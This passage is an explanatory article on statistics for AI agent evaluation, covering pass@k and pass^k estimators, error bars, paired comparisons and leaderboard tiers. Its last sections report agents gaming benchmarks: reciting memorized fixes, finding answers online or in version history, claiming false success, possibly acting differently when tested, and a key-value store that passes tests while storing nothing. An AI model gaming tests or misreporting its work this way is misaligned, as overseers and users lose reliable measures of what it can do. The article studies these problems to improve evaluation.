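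The formulas assume that the trials of a task are independent, which they are not if the agent can read notes or files left over from its last attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against the more basic mistake of setting n to the number of test cases that a grader runs on a single submission. A program that passes 12 of 20 test cases counts as one attempt, and it fails under the usual rule that every test case must pass.

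### Two common errors

It is tempting to skip the counting and put the observed pass rate c/n in place of p. For pass^2, this means squaring each task's rate and averaging the squares:

(4 × 1 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 0.52

The unbiased estimate was 0.50. With k = 5 the gap is wider, at 0.44 against 0.40.

A smaller example shows why this method is biased. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and an evaluator runs two trials. The agent passes both with probability 0.25, one with probability 0.5, and neither with probability 0.25. The squared pass rate is then 1, 0.25 or 0, and its average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. The counting formula gives 1 if both trials pass and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.25, the true value. Squaring the rate gives a higher average because it amounts to picking two trials while allowing the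 same trial to be picked twice, so one passing trial can count as two passes.

The same shortcut makes pass@k too low. For agent A, it gives 0.68 instead of 0.70 for pass@2 and 0.76 instead of 0.80 for pass@5. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that the shortcut always biases pass^k upward and pass@k downward. The bias shrinks as the number of trials grows, so an agent can appear to have a better pass@k just because it ran more trials. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, some of the bias remained even with more than five times as many samples as k.

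An online explainer, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), makes this error. It gives the counting formula for pass@k but defines pass^k as (c/n)^k. Its example is a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts, for which it calculates a pass^3 of 34.3%. The unbiased estimate is C(70, 3)/C(100, 3), or 33.9%. The difference is small with 100 trials of one task, but most evaluators run fewer, which makes it larger.

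Raising the suite-wide average to the power k is a much more serious error. Agent A's pass@1 is 0.60, so this method gives a pass^2 of 0.60² = 0.36 instead of 0.50. For k = 5, it gives 0.08 instead of 0.40. The corresponding calculation for pass@5, 1 − 0.40^5, gives 0.99 instead of 0.80.

These results would be right if the agent had a 60% chance of passing every task. But agent A passed four of the tasks every time, so repetition lowers its success rate on those little or not at all. It never passed tasks 9 and 10, so extra attempts may not help on those. More trials would not correct this error, because it comes from differences between tasks and not from sampling.

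Anthropic's guide illustrates pass^k with an agent that has a 75% success rate per trial and therefore a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row. This calculation is correct for a single task or for a suite in which every task has the same success rate, but a reader could easily misapply it to a suite's average. The guide also says that by k = 10, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%, but this need not happen when success rates differ between tasks. If agent A is certain to pass the tasks it passed in every trial and cannot pass the tasks it failed in every trial, its pass@k cannot rise above 0.80 and its pass^k cannot fall below 0.40.

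The figure of 0.08 (0.60^5) is roughly the chance that five requests all succeed when each is picked at random from the ten tasks. If one task is picked at random and sent to the agent five times, the chance that all five attempts succeed is about 40%, which is pass^5. Pass^k measures only repeated attempts at the same task, so it is a poor guide to how an agent will handle a day's work made up of many different tasks.

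### When to use which

Pass@k measures what an agent could achieve if something always picked out its successful attempt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* calls this an oracle, meaning a selector that knows the test results. One version of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with a single attempt, and produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them with 100 attempts per problem. Choosing the program whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, without running the tests, gave a success rate of 44.5%, so most of the gain from the extra attempts depended on having the tests.

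Pass@k is therefore a realistic measure when a reliable check exists at the time of use, such as a complete set of tests or a proof checker. The agent's own judgment is rarely reliable enough, because agents often claim success without achieving it, as they did in AnalysisBench. An unreliable check is also more likely to accept at least one bad attempt as k grows. If a check wrongly accepts 15% of bad attempts, independently each time, an agent that never succeeds would have an apparent pass@10 of 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%.

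The retries also have to be practical and harmless. Running a short program 100 times takes little time or computing power, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that retrying a long task can use a lot of both. Some actions also cannot be repeated safely. If an agent refunds the wrong customer on its first attempt, succeeding on the second does not undo the harm.

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, criticizes pass@k as "exponentially forgiving". A twenty-sided die rolls a 20 only 5% of the time, yet its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker would use pass@k only for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no people in the loop, because a person who watches an agent fail nine times will not be satisfied when the tenth attempt succeeds. This is a good argument against publishing pass@k for a large k as though it were an ordinary success rate, but a weaker one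 against using it to find out which tasks an agent can solve at all.

Milletarì and Kundu used it this way to compare a model before and after further training on business tasks. The trained model had a higher pass@1, but at k = 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training had apparently made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve without enabling it to solve many new ones, a distinction that pass@1 alone could not have shown.

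Pass^k suits agents that perform the same task many times with nobody checking each result. In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) chose it for 101 tasks taken from Microsoft's business-management software. They ran each task five times and report pass^5, which with five trials is the share of tasks passed every time. They chose not to report pass@k because they believe software engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than about whether one of many retries succeeds.

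On the bug-fixing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had a mean success rate of 68.5% and GPT-5.2-Codex in GitHub Copilot had 60.8%, but both had a pass^5 of 49.5%. Although the two ran on slightly different versions of the suite, the example shows that an agent with a higher average success rate is not necessarily more consistent.

Sun and Hansen reran any trial that ended without a submission, even if the agent never finished, until one was completed. This rule fits poorly with their reason for choosing pass^5. An engineer waiting for an answer would count an agent that never finishes as a failure, so the published pass^5 may be somewhat too high for the purpose they describe. Grading errors can make pass^5 too low. If a grader wrongly fails 10% of good work, independently each time, a perfect agent would have a pass^5 of 0.90^5, or 59%.

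A change to an agent can raise pass^k and lower pass@k. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a program that checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. On BFCL, a suite of tasks on calling software functions, adding the program raised pass^3 for all nine agents tested but lowered pass@3 for five of them. For those five, whether the program appears to help depends on which measure is reported.

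The best settings can also depend on the measure. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. Anyone who publishes pass@k next to pass@1 should therefore say whether both came from the same settings. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend considering pass@k and pass^k together, with pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. For one of their agents, the two were 37 points apart at k = 5.

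### More attempts than trials

The formulas don't work when k is larger than n, because five trials, for example, can't form a group of six. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when n is smaller than k. In outline, the expected value of anything calculated from n trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so the two can't be equal for every value of p.

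*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding tasks to the suite doesn't solve the problem either. With one trial per task, an agent that has a 50% chance on every task is indistinguishable from one that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, even in a suite of a million tasks. Yet pass@2 is 0.75 for the first agent and 0.50 for the second.

Agent A's pass@50 depends heavily on tasks 9 and 10. If the agent had a 10% chance of passing either task on each attempt, it would still fail all five trials of that task 59% of the time, but it would almost certainly pass at least once in 50 attempts. Its pass@50 could therefore be close to 0.80 or close to 1, and five trials per task are too few to tell which.

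To predict results for k larger than n, an evaluator has to assume how success probabilities are spread across tasks. Evaluators commonly assume a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to the observed counts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) tests predictions of this kind against 10,000 recorded samples per problem, for values of k up to 10,000. These forecasts can help when failures are rare but serious, or when more trials would cost too much. They should be labelled as forecasts, since a different assumption could fit the same counts and give another answer.

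The limit applies to each task separately. If nine tasks have five trials and the tenth has only three because two crashed, the evaluator cannot calculate pass^5 for the full suite. The best solution is to rerun the two crashed trials. Otherwise, the evaluator can report pass^3 for all ten tasks, since dropping the tenth to report pass^5 would change the suite.

### Weighting tasks and categories

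All the calculations above give each task the same weight. An evaluator can choose other weights, as long as they add up to 1:

score = w₁ × (estimate for task 1) + w₂ × (estimate for task 2) + …

Milletarì and Kundu explain that pass@k and pass^k must be calculated for each task first and then combined in a weighted average. Averaging the pass rates first would reintroduce the larger of the two errors above.

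The usual alternative to weighting tasks equally is weighting categories equally. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the model GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail trials and 35% of the airline trials. Its average would be 53% over all 165 tasks but 48% over the two categories. The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. A hypothetical agent that passed 56% of retail trials and 45% of airline trials would score slightly lower than GPT-4o when tasks are weighted equally (52.7% against 53.1%) but higher when categories are (50.5% against 48%).

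Giving each category equal weight makes sense when the category sizes are an accident of how the tasks were collected, but small categories can then have a large influence. BC-Bench has 21 inventory tasks but only three about customer relationships. With equal weight for each of its ten areas, one customer-relationship task would count as much as seven inventory tasks. Going from always failing that task to always passing it would raise the overall score by 3.3 points, compared with one point if all tasks had equal weight. Publishing each category's pass rate and number of tasks lets readers apply their own weights, such as weights based on how often they expect each kind of request.

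Pooling trials can also weight tasks unintentionally when some tasks have more trials than others. Suppose an engineer suspects tasks 9 and 10 are broken and runs agent A on each of them another 15 times, and it fails every time. The pooled rate drops to 30/80, or 37.5%, while the average over tasks stays at 60%.

The measured pass rate is biased if the number of trials depends on their results, even if the evaluator counts every trial and averages over many tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task and the evaluator keeps running it until it passes once, the recorded rate is 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, depending on how many trials it took, and averages 69%. The estimators for pass@k and pass^k have the same weakness, because they assume n was fixed in advance. An agent in use can stop retrying as soon as it succeeds, but an evaluator estimating pass@k needs to run all the planned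 trials.

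## Error bars, numbers of trials and comparisons between agents

Agent A's pass@1 of 60% came from 50 trials, and another 50 would probably have given a different figure. To judge whether an agent that scores 60% is really better than one that scores 57%, a reader needs to know how much scores usually vary by chance.

### How much a score changes between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds (R2E-Gym and their own minimal nano-agent) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

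The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, but its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A researcher who ran it once, made a change that had no effect and ran it again could have reported a five-point improvement. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. At that setting a model always picks its most probable next token, so in theory every run should be identical, but rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token is most probable. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at the normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. One pair of runs at temperature 0 was identical for 93 tokens of a task about Django's Paginator class. Then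 one run went on to search for the class and the other to check the source code. The first looked in a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the ability being measured. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

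The 37-point gap between pass@5 and pass^5 mentioned earlier comes from these trajectories. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The gap is the share of tasks on which five trials would include both a pass and a fail. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, it was 27 points.

### Variation within tasks and between tasks

Suppose that a suite has T tasks and an agent makes n independent trials of each. Its probability of passing task i is pᵢ. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a single verdict has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of n verdicts has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The success rate averages these results over T tasks, so the variance due to the randomness of the trials is

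variance on these tasks = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_T(1 − p_T)] / (n × T²)

This is the whole uncertainty for someone who cares only about these T tasks. But if the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, another sample might have been easier or harder. Let τ² be the variance of the success probability across that population, and let w be the average of p(1 − p). Milletarì and Kundu show that the two kinds of variation add up:

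variance for the population = τ²/T + w/(n × T)

More tasks reduce both terms, while more trials reduce only the second.

The square root of either variance is a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For agent A's ten tasks, only the four with mixed results contribute to the first formula. Their values of p(1 − p), using the observed pass rates, are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. Observed rates slightly understate the variance, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for this:

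0.80 / (4 × 10²) = 0.0020, so the standard error is √0.0020, or 4.5 points

For the population of such tasks, the evaluator calculates the variance of the ten observed pass rates, which is 0.178, and divides it by the number of tasks. The observed rates already contain the randomness of the trials, so there is nothing to add:

0.178 / 10 = 0.0178, so the standard error is √0.0178, or 13.3 points

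A common mistake is to treat the 50 trials as 50 independent pieces of evidence, which gives √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points.

| Method | Standard error | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Variation within tasks | 4.5 points | Average success on these ten tasks |
| Variation between task averages | 13.3 points | Average success on tasks of this kind |
| All 50 trials treated as independent | 6.9 points | Neither |

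The 4.5-point figure is appropriate for a developer who reruns the same ten tasks after every change to a scaffold, while the 13.3-point figure is appropriate for anyone who treats those tasks as examples of a kind of work. The larger figure is still calculated as if the tasks were a random sample, so it does not include the error from an unrepresentative suite.

The figure of 6.9 points would be roughly right if agent A had attempted 50 different tasks once each. Spreading the 50 trials over 50 tasks would have nearly halved the uncertainty about the population, whereas more trials of the same ten tasks would have reduced it very little. The observed rates have a variance of 0.178, of which about 0.020 comes from the randomness of the trials and 0.158 from real differences between tasks. Even with unlimited trials of these ten tasks, the standard error would be √(0.158/10), or 12.6 points.

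Treating repeated trials of the same task as independent understates the standard error, and the problem gets worse as trials accumulate. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, the correct standard error for the population of tasks was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 trials as independent gave 2.5. With more trials, the incorrect figure keeps shrinking towards zero, even though the agent has still attempted only 20 tasks.

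Repeated runs can reduce the standard error only to a limit, which is lower for larger suites but still noticeable at 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym passed 34.4% of trials, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the tasks were a random sample, a single run would have a standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Ten runs would reduce it to 1.6 points, and more runs could not bring it below about 1.5.

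*TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026) handles repeated trials correctly. Agents attempted each of its 100 tasks on interpreting data from early drug research three times. The best agent passed 178 of 300 trials, or 59.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.1% to 67.6% calculated from the 100 task averages. Treating the 300 trials as independent would have given a narrower interval of 53.8% to 64.9%.

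Confidence intervals that reflect only the differences between runs on the same tasks are open to criticism when a suite is meant to represent a wider ability. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to the intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper for this reason. Wang accepts such intervals when the particular tasks are what matters, as in a driving test whose questions are published in advance. Even then, the standard deviation of a few full-run scores is a poor estimate of the noise between runs. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, calculating the variance within each task and averaging the results gave an estimate whose own variance was about 500 times smaller.

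### Intervals for one trial per task

With one trial per task, an evaluator cannot separate the two kinds of variation, but can still calculate a confidence interval for the success rate across the population of tasks. The usual interval is the observed success rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/T) and T is the number of tasks. This normal interval is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. If an agent passes every task, for example, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though the agent might fail other tasks from the same population.

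The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates would make the observed result unsurprising, using the standard error that each of those true rates would imply. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (p + z²/(2T)) / (1 + z²/T)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/T + z²/(4T²)) / (1 + z²/T)

The difference matters for suites that agents rarely pass. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long tasks in business software, and the best agent completed only 3.8% of them. The table compares the two intervals for four results: two from *SaaS-Bench*, one from EmailBench, and the 12 successes in 12 attempts on the Zero Energy network.

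| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on EmailBench, 69 of 206 | 27.0% to 39.9% | 27.4% to 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on SaaS-Bench, 4 of 106 | 0.1% to 7.4% | 1.5% to 9.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 on SaaS-Bench, 1 of 106 | −0.9% to 2.8% | 0.2% to 5.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% |

The Zero Energy trials all had the same target, so the last interval describes only the chance of breaking into that network under the test's conditions.

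Singh and colleagues report Wilson intervals for EmailBench and warn that these leave out variability in the model and the judge. This warning is partly overstated. If the tasks are a random sample, each verdict reflects both the choice of task and chance variation in the trial, so the interval covers both. It does not account for a judge that is consistently too lenient, and it cannot show how much a second run would reduce the uncertainty.

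Miller recommends the normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), for suites with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in their reply, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, that many specialised suites are too small for it. They simulated suites of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks with known true success rates. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws tasks from the suite with replacement and recalculates the score, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

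Wilson intervals performed well, as did a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After S passes in T tasks, its interval is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + T − S. Bowyer and colleagues do not give a suite size above which the normal approximation is safe, because that size depends on the data. The alternatives take one line of code and do no worse on large suites, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation.

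Neither method can use agent A's 30 passes in 50 trials, because that would repeat the mistake of treating the trials as independent. A standard choice is to work from the ten task averages and replace 1.96 with 2.26, the Student's t multiplier for ten observations. This gives an interval of 30% to 90%.

### Related tasks

All these formulas treat the tasks as independent, but suites often contain several tasks built on the same document, website or software project. An agent that understands the project will tend to do well on all of them. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error:

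SE² = (sum over clusters of [total deviation in the cluster]²) / T²

When tasks in a cluster have similar results, their deviations from the average score have the same sign and add up, which makes the standard error larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error, which accounts for this, was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analysed 129 public submissions and found that differences between projects account for a median of 3.4% of the variance in results. Even a share this small matters when there are many tasks per project. If each project supplies m tasks and ρ is the share of variance between projects, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by about

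1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the 12 projects supplied about 42 tasks each, the factor would be 2.4, and the standard error for a wider population of projects would be about 1.5 times the ordinary one. The true increase is probably larger because a few projects supply most of the tasks.

The same problem affects anyone who tests on part of a suite to save money. In Qiu's data, 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole suite. The usual corrections fail when there are few clusters. Bootstrap 95% intervals that resampled whole projects contained the full-suite score only 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one, because a sample from one project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other agents' published results and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, which brought their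 coverage to 94% or 95%.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose that agent B also makes five trials of each of the ten tasks:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, passes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B, passes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B's lead in points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

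B's success rate is 68%, 8 points above A's. An unpaired comparison combines the two agents' separate standard errors, 13.3 and 12.7 points:

√(13.3² + 12.7²) = 18.4 points

An 8-point lead is not unusual by this measure, but most of the 18.4 points account for the possibility that one agent faced harder tasks than the other, and here both faced the same tasks. A paired comparison uses the ten differences in the bottom row. Their standard deviation is 10.3 points, so the standard error of their average is 10.3/√10, or 3.3 points.

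The lead is now 2.4 standard errors, which most researchers would call statistically significant, meaning that equally good agents would show so large a gap less than 5% of the time. However, a standard error of 3.3 points is too small to be believable. The randomness of five trials per task has a variance of 0.0020 for A and, by the same formula, 0.0018 for B. Together they imply a standard error of at least √0.0038, or 6.2 points, even if B's true advantage were the same on every task. The estimate of 3.3 points was lower because the ten differences happened to be unusually similar, which can easily happen in so small a suite. With a standard error of 6.2 points, the lead is only 1.3 standard errors. A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. B is ahead on four tasks and behind on none, but four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. B may well be better, but these trials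 do not establish it.

Pairing is still the right method, and it can reveal a difference between two agents even when their separate intervals overlap. Le and colleagues write that the overlapping intervals of their best agents show a leading group and no clear winner. The interval for Claude Opus 4.8 in the scaffold Pi (51.1% to 67.6%) overlaps heavily with that for the same model in Claude Code (45.9% to 63.4%). But when they matched results across three Claude Opus models, Pi led Claude Code by 4.4 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 that excludes zero.

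Wang compared many pairs of models and found that pairing, which means comparing two models' results problem by problem, works best when combined with repeated trials. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing the results or averaging over many attempts lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same problems tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so once the results are paired, most of the remaining noise comes from the randomness of individual attempts.

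Many published comparisons give only the two agents' success rates. For these, Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one trial per task, the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/T), the standard error of one agent's score. For two agents near 78% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, so a gap under 3.6 points would not be significant. Evaluators who have the individual pass/fail results can calculate the paired standard error directly, which is more accurate. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this and also handles clustered tasks.

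### Planning the number of tasks and trials

An evaluator should decide beforehand how small a difference the test needs to detect. The chance of detecting a real difference of a given size is called the power of the test, and the usual target is 80%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of full runs each agent needs as

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the true difference, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for a 5% significance level) and 0.84 (for 80% power). The three columns use the lowest, median and highest values of σ from their experiments.

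| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

At the median, confirming a one-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes 36 runs of each agent, or 36,000 trials in total. These numbers apply only to differences on the suite's own 500 tasks. Nine runs of each agent could show that one is 2 points better on those tasks, but would not show whether it is better on other tasks.

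For a population of tasks, Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed:

T = 2.8² × (ω² + w_A/n + w_B/n) / Δ²

The new term, ω², is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents. It is large if the agents do better on different tasks and zero if the difference is the same on every task. The estimates of w for agents A and B are 0.10 and 0.09. If ω² were zero, detecting a true difference of 8 points would take about 47 tasks with five trials each or 233 tasks with one trial each. These come to 235 and 233 trials per agent, so extra trials per task would be about as useful as extra tasks. If ω² were 0.02, it would take about 71 tasks with five trials each (355 trials per agent) or 257 with one, so it would be better to add tasks than to repeat them.

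The number of tasks needed therefore depends on how similar the agents are. Assuming an ω² of 1/9 and no randomness within questions, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new suites contain at least 1,000. Most agent suites are much smaller. But two versions of one agent usually differ much less from task to task than Miller assumes. One of Wang's examples compares the SWE-bench Verified results of two models trained from the same starting point. The randomness of single attempts contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the differences between tasks did. A developer comparing such versions can learn a lot from repeated trials on a few hundred tasks.

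### Statistical tiers

A leaderboard compares many agents at once, so some differences can appear significant by chance. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and if all 30 were equally good, about 22 pairs would still appear significantly different at the 5% level. Some researchers therefore group agents into tiers.

Dong, Zhan and Hu build tiers by working down the ranking. The top agent leads the first tier, and each agent below joins that tier unless it is significantly worse than the leader. The first significantly worse agent leads the next tier. To decide what counts as significant, they calculate a paired test statistic for every pair of agents. They then shuffle the agents' names within each task thousands of times and record the largest statistic from each shuffle. If the agents were equally good, their names would be interchangeable, so the shuffles show how large a gap chance alone can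 produce anywhere in the table. A pair differs significantly if its statistic exceeds the largest statistic from at least 95% of the shuffles. They then set that pair aside and test the remaining pairs again. In simulations with ten equal agents, this procedure wrongly split them 3% to 6% of the time.

On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of September 2026, the top ten agents form a single tier. Their scores span 3.6 points, and the largest gap between adjacent agents is 1.4 points. Two years earlier, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also form one tier. The seven leading OSWorld-Verified agents with task-level results form two tiers.

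The test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, so it would probably put ten agents that score within 3.6 points of each other in a single tier, even if some are really 2 or 3 points better than others. The number of tiers also depends on which tasks are used. When Dong, Zhan and Hu resampled the 500 tasks, the SWE-bench top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simpler test. With one trial per task, only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails can show which is better. McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would divide those tasks at least as unevenly. Neighbouring agents in the top 30 typically had different results on 61 tasks, so one would have to lead by about 17 tasks to be significantly better. The median lead was one task, and none of the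 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. On the full SWE-bench suite of 2,294 tasks, the typical lead was 42 tasks, and 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

The tier boundaries depend on how strictly the researchers correct for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues put eight of the 30 agents in the top tier without a correction and 19 with one. The stricter shuffling procedure of Dong, Zhan and Hu leaves 23 in the top tier. Anyone who publishes tiers should state which correction they used, if any, and readers should give little weight to an agent falling just below a boundary.

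Sharing a tier does not prove that two agents are equally good. Proving that would require choosing a difference small enough to ignore and showing that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each passed 396 of the 500 tasks, including 18 that the other failed. The standard error of the difference is √36/500, or 1.2 points, so even with identical scores, either agent could be about 2.4 points better than the other on tasks of this kind.

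## Passing without the ability the task was meant to test

A confidence interval shows how much a success rate could vary by chance, but not whether the agent passed by using the ability the task was meant to test. If a model learned some of the solutions in training, more trials will only measure the inflated rate more precisely. An agent can also find the answer during the trial, or pass the tests without doing the intended task. It may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, which can raise or lower the rate.

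### Remembering the solution

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the tasks or solutions later used to test it. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its tasks come from public projects whose code many developers use to train their models.

OpenAI first noticed signs of this among the 31 nearly impossible SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1) and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. An equally skilled programmer who did not know Django's later history would probably have failed the tests.

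To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the suite. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to try different ways of eliciting details. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. Where the evidence of contamination was strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning.

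All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2, given an identifier and a fragment of the issue, wrote out the developer's fix, including the exact condition the developer added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of the change and the new pattern for checking usernames.

Such answers are hard to explain unless the models had seen the tasks or the fixes. They don't show how many passes depended on memory, because OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected. A model that recalls a fix under persistent questioning may not recall it while working on the bug. But OpenAI did find evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. On SWE-bench Pro, its probes found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete patch word for word.

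An easier test is to compare pass rates on tasks from before and after the date when a model's training data ends. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a suite of visual programming tasks, made this comparison and found no advantage from memory. GPT-4o did better on issues that developers had resolved after its cutoff than on earlier ones. The comparison can miss contamination if the later tasks are easier, and a result for one model does not apply to models trained since.

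A scaffold can also overfit to a suite, even if the model has never seen the solutions. *SWE-rebench* (2025) points out that researchers often develop and tune scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench. This may partly explain the gap that *SWE-bench Goes Live!* reports between pass rates on SWE-bench tasks and on fresh issues.

### Finding the answer during the trial

An agent with a web browser may find the test suite online. Kapoor and colleagues searched trajectories from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search large numbers of records for behaviours that a user describes. On AssistantBench, a suite of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had found the correct answer in the published dataset or in a research paper. They checked a sample of the flagged trajectories by hand, which limits false alarms but does not reveal cases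 that Docent missed.

The scaffold can supply answers too. One of τ-bench's official agents gave the model worked examples, some of which were tasks from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the trials, and dropped the results.

In programming tasks, the project's version history may contain the answer. According to a blog post by the software vendor Noqta, Claude Opus 4.7 read that history in over 12% of its SWE-bench Pro environments. An agent can read the history without copying a fix from it, but the large drops in Cursor's test, described earlier, suggest that copying was common when agents could access the history and the internet.

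### Satisfying the tests without doing the job

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test but no longer stored anything. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value when it was requested.

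Two faults made this possible. Nobody had written down the requirement that the store keep the values it receives, and the test data was predictable, unlike real data. Krentsel and colleagues call the first a requirement gap and the second a model gap, where "model" means the assumptions about the conditions of use. More realistic test data would have exposed this program, but the requirement would still have been missing. The researchers admit that they had not thought to write it down, since it is obvious to anyone who wants a database.

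The result is a false pass, but not for the same reason as when a patch overlooks an unusual case. An agent may accidentally leave in a timing bug that the tests miss. It may instead remove the locks that prevent such bugs in order to make the program faster, and if the tests still pass, the fault has raised its score. Krentsel and colleagues use the term reward hacking only for this second kind of case. Reward hacking is likely to grow as agents get better at improving their scores, whereas accidental bugs should become rarer.

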